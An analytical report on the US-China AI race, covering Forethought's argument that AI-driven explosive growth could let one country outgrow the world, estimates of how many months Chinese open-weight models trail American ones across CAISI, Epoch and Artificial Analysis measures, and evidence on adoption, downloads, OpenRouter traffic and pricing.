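A fixed lag matters little at ordinary growth rates, but a great deal if growth is fast enough. If economies double every month, a country eight months behind is eight doublings behind, so its income is 1/256 of the leader's, or about 0.4%. The research organisation Forethought has examined whether AI could produce growth like this. Its 2025 paper, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, argues that with such growth a country could dominate all others without attacking anyone.

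The argument assumes that AI and robots can do all mental and physical work. A country could then turn output into more workers, who would produce more output, and its growth rate would rise as its economy grew. Forethought illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), in which Y₀ is the economy's starting size and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times the economy's current size, so bigger economies grow faster.

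Suppose two economies produce 60% and 40% of world output, and *k* is set so that the larger initially grows at 6% a year and the smaller at 4%. The larger economy's share rises to 69% after 10 years, 86% after 15 and 93% after 16. Under the equation, its output becomes infinite during the seventeenth year, which is impossible, so growth would have to slow at some point. By then, the smaller economy might produce a negligible share of world output.

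Forethought considers several objections and concludes that a country could probably outgrow the world only under demanding conditions. It would need all of the following:

1. AI and robots automate nearly all work, and growth keeps accelerating.
2. The country, or a bloc of countries that it belongs to, produces more than half of world output. Otherwise everyone else could trade together and outgrow it.
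3. It is willing to sacrifice some output at first, because no country makes everything it needs. Chips, for example, depend on suppliers in many countries.
4. Its government can stop its own companies from selling abroad the products and services that would let others catch up.
5. Other countries fail to copy or steal the technology for long enough.
6. No other country intervenes by force. Forethought sets this question aside, but it is the danger that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

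The United States and its allies already meet the second condition together. Forethought also thinks the United States could meet it alone if AI raised its share of world output as industrialisation raised Britain's. The first condition is much less certain. Karger and colleagues report that even Erdil and Besiroglu, who set out the case for explosive growth, gave it only about even odds this century if AI could replace human labour broadly.

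Forethought is least sure that a country could stop its technology from spreading. Spies and hackers are hard to keep out, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, a single graph of its performance helped others reproduce the method. Companies would also have strong commercial reasons to sell. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. An American company with very capable AI would therefore earn more by advising German manufacturers than by refusing to deal with them, and the new machines would then be in Germany.

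A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that secrets would be easier to keep once AI did the research, because no human employees would be left to leak or spy and the leader's AI would be good at stopping hackers. On this view, even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps only months, could outgrow the world if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. A lead of months would then matter again, but only if factories and robots multiplied almost as quickly as software improved. If rapid software progress ran out while construction still had years to go, other countries would have time to obtain similar AI and build their own factories.

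Some countries that started behind have caught up, and others have not. Britain's income per person was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, according to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Industrial growth spread unevenly even though the steam engine was not a secret. Japan and South Korea started far behind the United States and came close to its income per person within a few decades, largely by adopting technology that others had developed. The United States and China both have the engineers, factories and capital to copy each other quickly, so they have less reason to fear being left behind than countries like Mali do.

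Even an enormous lead might not last. Once the leader reached the limits of what technology can do, its growth would slow and others could catch up. Forethought suggests that the leader could make its position permanent by claiming unowned resources before others catch up, above all the sun's energy. Only about a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth.

The United States would lose out in this scenario only if China gained more than half of world output, perhaps with its allies, and kept its technology from Americans. Chinese companies currently publish their best models, and Gordon reported that Xi said in July 2026 that China would keep encouraging open source. Xi could reverse that policy if Chinese AI became valuable enough to hoard. For now, American export controls are the closest thing to a deliberate effort to stop AI from spreading. Forethought thinks the most likely way for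 anyone to outgrow the rest of the world is for the United States and its allies to extend those controls, which would leave China behind.

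## How far Chinese open-weight models trail the best American models

The eight-month lag in the calculations above comes from one test of one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. Other estimates from that year put the best Chinese open-weight models from about six weeks to ten months behind the best American models. Part of that spread reflects real changes in the gap as companies in both countries released stronger models. But estimates for the same model in the same month also differ several-fold, depending on which tasks the evaluators chose and how they converted scores into months of lag.

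### How a score becomes a lag

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that evaluators can mark, such as maths problems or faults in a computer program. Models released a year apart have often taken different benchmarks, so their percentages are hard to compare. CAISI gets round this with item response theory, a technique that psychologists developed for exams. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves the task is

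p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is 50%. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all its results together. A model can get an overall score even if it has no results on some benchmarks, because other models' results show how hard its tasks were. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), 400 points on the resulting scale mean a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and a 90% chance is odds of 9.

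Evaluators measure the lag by finding when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score. Scores rarely match exactly because companies release models weeks or months apart. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) placed Kimi K3 between two OpenAI models on one scale. The lag was 5.3 months counting from the weaker model's release in February, or 4.4 months counting from the stronger model's release in March.

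The alternative is to draw a straight line through each country's record-setting models and measure the time between the lines. CAISI does this, starting with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Scaling01 prefers lines because they depend less on the timing of any one release, but concedes that they hide sudden breaks in a trend. If Kimi K3 was such a break, the lines would overstate how far behind it was.

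Both methods measure how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. That lag may differ from the time China will take to match today's best American model, which has to be forecast.

A score gap is another measure, and it isn't proportional to the lag in time. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 1260. American models had taken more than eight months to gain those 460 points. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 999 in February, so more than half of the gain came in the last two and a half months. A Chinese model level with Opus 4.6 that April would have had 57% of DeepSeek's score gap but only about 30% of its lag. The score gap also widens as soon as an American company releases a much better model, while the date on which American models passed DeepSeek's level doesn't change.

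### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved.

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (unpublished) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
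| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Maths | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Maths | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Maths | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| All five | Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

On six of the nine benchmarks, DeepSeek came within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5, and it beat Opus 4.6 on all three maths competitions. On the other three benchmarks, it trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points. Two of those three, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, were the only benchmarks whose tasks the public cannot see. PortBench, which CAISI wrote, tests whether a model can rewrite a software tool in a different programming language. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles, and its owners have shown the set used here to only a few outsiders.

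By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, whereas CAISI committed to its list before seeing any results. To make sure it was running the model properly, CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The six-month difference between the two estimates therefore seems to come from the choice of tests rather than a mistake in running them.

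A gap of 460 points means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 14 times DeepSeek's, because 10^(460/400) is roughly 14. On tasks that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek succeeds about 7% of the time. On tasks that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, DeepSeek succeeds 88% of the time, so their success rates differ less on easy tasks. CAISI's margin of error is 28 points either way for each model, which puts the ratio of their odds between about 11 and 18.

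Such a large ratio can look modest in a table of percentages, because benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. For example, a benchmark might have equal numbers of three kinds of task, which the leader solves 99%, 50% and 7% of the time. A model with one-fourteenth of the leader's odds on each task would solve them 88%, 7% and 0.5% of the time. The leader would average 52% and the follower 32%, a smaller gap than on DeepSeek's three worst benchmarks.

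Nathan Lambert, who helps build open models at the research institute Ai2, argued in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that an average can conceal one result that is very different from the rest. He was discussing another index, but the objection also applies to CAISI's scale. DeepSeek's overall score of 800 doesn't show that the model is close to the frontier in maths but far behind in abstract reasoning.

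The overall score also depends on the weights chosen. CAISI weights the five fields equally, so ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning among the nine benchmarks, counted for about as much as the three maths competitions together. Scaling01 objects to weights picked by hand and prefers the Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch uses a formula similar to CAISI's, but also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from slightly weaker ones. CAISI assumes that every task does so equally well. It says it chose the simpler formula because it predicts results well.

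CAISI repeated the exercise in July with GLM-5.2, which Zhipu had released in June, and found it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. The apparent improvement since April may be partly because CAISI had dropped abstract reasoning from the tests, one of DeepSeek's weakest areas. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, slightly below DeepSeek V4 Pro and well below Opus 4.6, although Zhipu had placed its coding ability between that of the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

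Small details of a test can also affect scores. For the maths questions, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Zhipu that told GLM-5.2 how to set out its answers. Without that prompt, the model's maths scores were 5% to 10% lower.

### Averages and percentages

Estimates covering longer periods give lags similar to CAISI's. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones on its index by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, and every model that set a record was American. The average includes closed Chinese models as well as open-weight ones, and the data end around December 2025.

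Another analysis by Epoch AI, with data to about May 2026, compared the best open-weight models from any country with the best closed ones. Since January, the open-weight models had been four months behind on average, or 8 points. Epoch notes that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 were also about 8 points apart, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart, so the same gap in points can correspond to quite different lengths of time.

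Late in 2025, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used other organisations' data to estimate that open-weight models were four to eight months behind, and noted that the gap had narrowed over two years. Tests of hacking skill alone have found lags within that range, of four to seven months in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and six to seven months in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for Epoch.

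The most optimistic estimates for China give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by 10% to 15% on leading benchmarks over the year before June 2026. It put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the gap had fallen to about 3% by October, after DeepSeek released its V4.1 Flash model.

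China Daily also cited the AI Index, an annual survey from Stanford University, which called the gap "effectively closed". As of March 2026, the best American model led by 2.7% in Arena's user votes, up from Abiri's figure of 1.7% for February 2025. By this measure, China had fallen slightly further behind.

Percentages like these are hard to interpret because they depend on where a scale starts. DeepSeek's 800 points on CAISI's scale are 37% below GPT-5.5's 1260. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every score, the models would be just as far apart in ability, but the percentage gap would shrink to 20%. Arena's ratings work in a similar way, and a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds that users prefer the higher-rated model's answer. If the leading model had 1,500 points, a lead of 2.7% would be about 40 points, and users would prefer its answer about 56% of the time. That margin is narrow, but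 many everyday questions are easy enough for both models to answer well, and users' preferences on those questions are weak evidence of which model could solve a hard problem.

Chinese experts assess the gap differently. Zhang Yaqin, of Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of a Chinese government research academy, thought that Chinese models matched foreign ones in basic capabilities but were weaker at demanding reasoning and tool use. Both could be right if Zhang's shorter lag applies to basic capabilities but not to harder work.

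### Five lags for Kimi K3

Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that alarmed Washington in July 2026, shows how much the method matters. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranked it third on its Intelligence Index, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It judged Kimi K3 comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Scaling01 calculated four lags for Kimi K3 from two indexes. Raschka (2026) gives a fifth in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using the Progress Index, a scale that Artificial Analysis designed to compare models over long periods.

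| Measure | Kimi K3's lag |
|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Intelligence Index, trend lines | 2.9 months |
| Progress Index, nearest American model | 3.1 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, trend lines | 6.1 months |

The trend lines give a longer lag than the nearest models do on both indexes, because Kimi K3 was better than expected from earlier Chinese models. The starting date also makes a small difference, since Raschka counts from 27 July, when Moonshot published the weights, and scaling01 counts from the announcement eleven days earlier.

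The choice of tasks matters more. By scaling01's count, short coding problems and multi-step work by AI agents, both strengths of Kimi K3, made up 58% of the Intelligence Index at the time. Scaling01 considers the index a measure of everyday usefulness, not of general ability. Epoch's index also draws on harder mathematics, where Kimi K3 did worse. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, it scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Scaling01's Epoch figures are based on a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, calculated from a handful of benchmarks, some of which Moonshot ran itself. The true score could plausibly be between about 154 and 158.

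Moonshot's own results were more favorable to Kimi K3, which beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks the company reported, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on only 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agents, and none tested hacking, chemistry, biology or the handling of very long documents. Scaling01 concluded that Kimi K3 was comparable to the American frontier in coding, but that these benchmarks could not support any claim about overall ability.

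### Kimi's fall in the October rankings

In October 2026 Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page at first gave it 55 points on the Intelligence Index and fourth place. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced its set of tests, and the unchanged model's score fell to 46. The leader, now Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58, so the gap widened from three points under the old tests to 12 under the new ones.

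Artificial Analysis had removed three benchmarks, added two and revised three others. For the first time, most of the index came from tests with private questions or answers. In Terminal-Bench-Science, one of the two additions, agents carry out scientific research on a computer, and a task counts only if the work passes every check. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 34% of the tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63%. The gap was about as large on the revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, which contains very hard questions from many subjects. Kimi scored 37% and Opus 5.5 scored 68%.

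News reports since then have differed on the size of the score gap. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. That matches Artificial Analysis's figures for October, when the two leading models had 58 and 57 points, but American companies released stronger models in November. On 6 December, 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American AI models ahead again?"), gave newer results from the same index. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon had 62 each, and Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked 12th with 47, 18 points behind the leader.

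The gap grew by 15 points, nine from the change of tests and six from new releases. The new tests suggest that the old index had been understating the gap, at least for the kinds of work the new one covers. They do not show that Chinese models got worse in October. 祁, who runs an AI business, thought the change was reasonable because what matters now is whether a model can finish complex coding jobs, work for a long time without help and solve hard scientific problems.

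In the same week, Raschka calculated that the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind. On 3 December, Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a level that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. This lag is compatible with the 18-point gap and 12th place, because American developers released several better models in those three months and each of them pushed Kimi down the ranking.

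Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out. Raschka's figure of 93 days also includes the 29 days that followed, and it will grow by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. EconoTimes wrote that Kimi had reached the American level "within 93 days", but Moonshot had needed only 64. Customers could use Kimi through Moonshot's own service even earlier, since Artificial Analysis had tested it by 27 October, 56 days after Fable 5.1's release.

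### American and Chinese open-weight models compared

Meta once led in open-weight models. By Raschka's measure, its Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the closed frontier at its release in July 2024, compared with 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and 95 days for Kimi K3 in July 2026. Chinese open-weight models before Llama 3.1 were notably further behind.

The lead among open-weight models then passed to China. Lambert wrote in February 2026 that the open models that set off debate about catching the frontier had almost always been Meta's Llamas, but over the previous 12 months they had all been Chinese. Researchers, who used to run most of their experiments on Llama, had also switched to Alibaba's Qwen as their default. Lambert thought open models had stayed about six months behind the best closed ones throughout this change.

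OpenAI tried to compete in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, which scored about 141 on Epoch's index. A Qwen model that Alibaba had released eleven days earlier scored about 146. In November, CAISI (2025) compared gpt-oss with Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on eight benchmarks, and Kimi won seven. It solved 56% of the software problems in SWE-Bench Verified against 43% for gpt-oss, and correctly answered 84% of the science questions in GPQA against 71%. The only benchmark gpt-oss won was one of the two hacking tests.

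During 2026 the lead among open-weight models passed mostly from one Chinese company to another. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026) named Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 the best open-weight model in April. CAISI thought Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was probably the best in June, and Moonshot then regained the lead with Kimi K3. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that the United States "lacks a competitive open-weight alternative" at the price and performance customers want.

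Eleven days later, on 1 December, Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which Raschka ranks first among American open-weight models, with 323 points on the Progress Index. Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached that level 177 days earlier, so Ergo was about six months behind the closed frontier and three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ergo still marks an American recovery, because it must have scored higher than Kimi K3, the model that caused such alarm in July and whose weights Moonshot had released four months before Ergo. The first closed model to match Ergo came out in June, whereas the first to match Kimi K3 came out in April.

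That comparison uses a single index and a model that was two days old. If Ergo does worse on other tests, the gap between the two countries' open-weight models will be more than three months.

### Unpublished tests and harder tests

Developers can train a model on a published benchmark's questions, either deliberately or by failing to filter them out of web text. The model's score then overstates how well it can handle unfamiliar tasks. Håvard Tveit Ihle, who runs a private machine-learning benchmark, and others tried to measure this effect in *How far behind are open models?* (2026). They gathered about 110 comparisons from 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight at least partly private. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. On both, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and then grew. Limiting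 the comparison to Chinese open models made almost no difference from July 2024 onwards.

The lags that Ihle and his co-authors report are long partly because of how they count. They divide each benchmark into levels, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measure the time between a closed model first reaching each level and an open model doing so. Suppose that closed models reach 50% in January and 65% in June, and that an open model goes straight to 62% in October. The lag is nine months at the 50% level and four months at the 55% and 60% levels. Ihle's method counts both lags, whereas Raschka's would count only the four months, because the June model was the first to match the open model's score. Ihle's method suits a history of the gap, since it includes the long waits as well as the catching up. Raschka's is easier to interpret if the question is how far behind one new model is.

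The private tests have their own faults, which mostly exaggerate the gap. To keep their questions secret, evaluators often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a model that a host has set up badly will score lower. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. Testing closed American models on ARC-AGI requires sending its puzzles to the companies' servers, so some of the questions may leak. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running DeepSeek's weights on cloud servers it controlled, and still found a lag of eight months.

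Chinese models can still score well when the test questions are secret. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reported results from AA-Briefcase, a fully private test in which agents work through large collections of files and produce documents such as spreadsheets. Kimi K3 came second with 1543 points, just behind Fable 5 with 1574. Moonshot could not have trained on the tasks, so the model must have been good at this kind of office work.

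A benchmark's difficulty seems to affect the gap as much as its secrecy does. CAISI's hacking benchmark was public, yet DeepSeek fell further behind on it than on either of the unpublished ones. When Artificial Analysis revised its physics test in October, it removed 30 of the 70 questions because seven leading models had solved them every time. Removing questions that every model answers correctly tends to widen the gaps between scores. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 45%. Some of the widening that October therefore came from the test getting harder and would have happened even if every question had been public.

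The gap also depends on the kind of work. Lambert expected open models to stay closest in coding, because developers can train on public code from GitHub and a computer can check automatically whether a program works. The evidence from October is mixed and varies with the kind of programming tested. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding and other work at a computer's command line. But on FrontierCode, which tests whether the people in charge of a real software project would accept the model's changes, no open-weight model solved more than 28% of the tasks, while Opus 5.5 solved 46%.

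These differences affect both the economic and the security case for winning the race. A company that wants spreadsheets or ordinary code may be only a few weeks or months behind if it uses a Chinese model. A government that fears a scientific or military breakthrough has more reason to look at the hardest unpublished tests, where the lag has been about eight months or more.

Ihle and his co-authors suspect that the gap is larger on real work than on any benchmark. Developers tend to train models on tasks that a computer can mark, and most benchmark tasks are of that kind. The big American companies also have more business customers, whose complaints show them where a model fails in practice. Ihle and his co-authors call this speculation. Testing it would require giving Chinese and American models the same jobs inside companies and comparing how much of the work people had to redo.

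## Who uses Chinese models, and why

A model that trails by a few months on hard tests may still be good enough for most customers, and many have chosen Chinese models. But a country's AI "adoption" can mean either how widely its people and organisations use AI, whoever made it, or how much of the world's AI use runs on models its developers made.

### How many people use AI in each country

Surveys differ on which country uses AI more. CSIS compared a survey by the software company SAS and the research firm Coleman Parkes, another by the consultancy McKinsey, and an estimate by Microsoft.

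| Survey | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations that use generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Respondents who use AI | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | People of working age who use AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

The figures differ partly because they cover different groups. SAS and McKinsey asked people in organisations, whereas Microsoft's estimate covers everyone aged 15 to 64, including farmers, students and people without a job. Farming employs a much larger share of workers in China than in the United States, so Chinese companies could use AI as much as American ones even if a smaller share of Chinese people used it. The comparison also depends on how use is defined. SAS found more Chinese organisations using generative AI, but American ones were slightly ahead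 in "fully implementing" it.

McKinsey's totals are nearly equal, but the mix of work and private use differs by region. In Greater China, 25% of respondents used AI regularly for work only and 31% used it both for work and privately. In North America, the figures were 15% and 42%.

Microsoft's method may miss some Chinese use. The company starts with anonymous data from more than 1 billion Windows devices and adjusts for use on other devices, according to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) warns that coverage is limited in parts of China and that the estimate leaves out AI features built into other software, so someone who talks to an assistant inside a shopping app would probably not count. Even on Microsoft's figures, China had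 more users than the US because its population is so much larger. CSIS calculated that the figures implied about 150 million Chinese users and 58 million American ones.

American use has grown since then. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put it at 31.3% in the first quarter of 2026, and iFeng's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) reported a Microsoft estimate of 33.0% for the second. The United States ranked 21st in the world in both quarters. China was not in the top 25 in the first quarter, so Microsoft's estimate for it was presumably below that for Italy, which ranked 25th at 30.2%.

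These figures are a poor measure of economic benefit. Microsoft counts anyone who used a generative AI product during the period, so a person who asked a chatbot one question in three months counts the same as a programmer who works with one all day. CSIS also points out that American companies' use of Chinese models makes the two countries harder to compare, because some of America's success in adopting AI depends on Chinese developers.

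### Downloads and derived models

The most quoted evidence about whose models the world uses comes from Hugging Face downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open-weight language models. By March 2026, Chinese models had been downloaded 1.15 billion times in total, American models 723 million times and European models 163 million times. The Chinese total had overtaken the American one only in the summer of 2025.

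Qwen accounts for all of this lead. It had 942 million downloads, while all other Chinese models together had about 208 million, less than a third of the American total. About three-quarters of downloads were of small models, with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Kimi K3, by comparison, has 2.8 trillion. American developers do better in some larger sizes. Among models with 100 to 250 billion parameters, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads by May 2026, six times as many as the next most popular model. DeepSeek led among the very largest models, with 47% of downloads.

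Download counts don't measure how many people use a model. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, including those from automated systems that fetch the same small model each time they test software. A bank that downloads a model once and uses it to answer millions of customers may add only one to the count. Hugging Face's count also excludes downloads from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope.

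Estimates of the Chinese share of downloads also depend on which models are counted. Chinese models received about 62% of downloads in the year to March 2026, calculated from Lambert and Brand's totals. Hugging Face (2026) put the share over the past year at 41%. Lambert and Brand leave out image generators and several other kinds of model, which may explain much of the difference.

Derived models are better evidence of use, because making one requires working with the original. Developers make them by training a downloaded model further, for example on legal documents or a new language. Chinese models were the basis for 10% of new derived models in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026. Lambert and Brand could count only derived models whose makers published them and named the original, so these figures leave out, for example, a company that adapts Qwen and keeps the result private.

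### Traffic through OpenRouter

OpenRouter is an online marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models from competing companies. It publishes the number of tokens each model processes, which is a closer measure of actual use than downloads. In the week to 22 November 2026, it handled 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese and together processed 111 trillion tokens, while the other three, all American, processed 19 trillion. A year earlier, the platform handled 7 trillion tokens a week, and only one of the top nine models was Chinese.

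These figures cover only the top nine models, though news reports have treated them as national totals. The other models handled 38% of the traffic, so the Chinese share was at least 53% and the American share could have been from 9% to 47%. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 alone handled almost a third of all the traffic.

OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Yicai Global notes that OpenRouter's data leave out requests that go directly to model makers, through cloud companies or to privately run copies, as well as consumer apps such as ChatGPT. A company that has settled on Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic. OpenRouter is most useful to developers who compare models and switch between them, and they probably care more about price than most businesses do.

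These customers switch models quickly. Lambert and Brand found that Meta's share of traffic among the leading open models on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. A model that the phone maker Xiaomi released in December 2025 had 27.2% of that traffic by January 2026. Gul recounts that the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 and was in OpenRouter's top three by the end of the month. This is evidence against the fear that customers who choose a Chinese model will be stuck with it, at least where changing supplier takes only a few lines of code.

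### What businesses run and what they pay for

In May 2026, the research firm SlashData and Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, surveyed developers and found that open models were more widely used than closed ones but less likely to reach production, meaning a finished product or service. Among developers adding AI to their applications, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. But only 51% of the users of open models ran them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. By multiplication, about 40% of these developers had an open model in production and 45% had a closed one. The gap in production rates was wider at big companies, where 57% of the users of open models ran them in production, compared with 73% for closed models. The survey covered open models from every country, so the share of developers using Chinese ones was smaller.

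No one has a reliable count of the American companies that use Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China investigated for seven months and obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. The committees concluded that such use was already widespread but much of it hard to track. A software company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and sell it inside another product, and its customers may never learn where the model came from.

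Open models from all countries account for about 20% of tokens but only 4% of revenue, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. On those figures, open models earn about one-sixth as much per token as closed ones.

OpenRouter's users also spend more on American models, even though Chinese models get more traffic. *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* ("Chinese models lead in usage for the 30th week running"; Liu, 2026) breaks down the platform's spending by type of task. Software accounted for the largest share, at 40.2% of the total, and writing code alone accounted for 16.2%. Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of the money spent on writing code, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro with 10.1%. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017, by far the most used model on the platform, received 5.2%.

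Tokens are a poor guide to revenue because their prices vary widely. In April 2026, DeepSeek charged $3.48 million for a trillion tokens of V4 Pro output, but $14,500 for a trillion tokens of input that the model had recently processed and could reuse from memory. A developer can therefore top a traffic ranking while earning very little.

### How much cheaper Chinese models are

Price is the most common explanation for the popularity of Chinese models. Chen (2026) reported in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* that Roger Sheng, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, attributed their strength on OpenRouter to cost efficiency, but noted that American developers were also cutting prices. Most office work does not need the best model. A business can use a cheap one to summarise documents or answer routine customer questions, and pay for a frontier model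 only for hard problems.

The savings from using a Chinese model depend on what the business would have used instead. Popular claims of 30-fold or even 100-fold savings usually compare a cheap model with an expensive flagship. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, said that cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less for many routine tasks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. He compared using frontier AI for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods". A company that has been paying for a flagship model can save a great deal by switching to a cheaper one, but that could be an American model.

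CAISI tested that alternative in April 2026 by looking for an American model that was about as good as DeepSeek V4 Pro and did not cost much more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, qualified, with an overall score of 749 compared with DeepSeek's 800. CAISI then compared what the two models cost to run on the benchmark tasks that both solved correctly. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

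Prices for different kinds of token help explain why the result varied. DeepSeek charged $1.74 for a million tokens of new input, more than twice OpenAI's $0.75. Its output was cheaper, at $3.48 compared with $4.50, and its reused input cost about a fifth as much as OpenAI's. A task with a lot of new text would therefore favour GPT-5.4 mini, while a long job in which the model repeatedly returned to the same files would favour DeepSeek. The total also depends on how many tokens each model needs to reach an answer.

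CAISI's test could not have found a 30-fold saving, because it excluded American models that cost much more per token. It shows that in spring 2026 customers could get roughly the same ability from an American company at roughly the same price. CAISI did not count tasks that a model failed, although a business would have to redo them. It also used the developers' own prices, so it did not measure what a company would pay to run DeepSeek's weights on its own machines or through another host.

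At the frontier the discount is larger, though still far from 50-fold. Mozilla's September 2026 report on open-source AI used data up to the start of that month. The best open model then scored three points below the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at 60% of the price, and two points below Claude Fable 5 at 30% of its price, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and Krikorian has described the report as partly advocacy, but the comparisons use published prices and another organisation's scores.

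### Control, licences and languages

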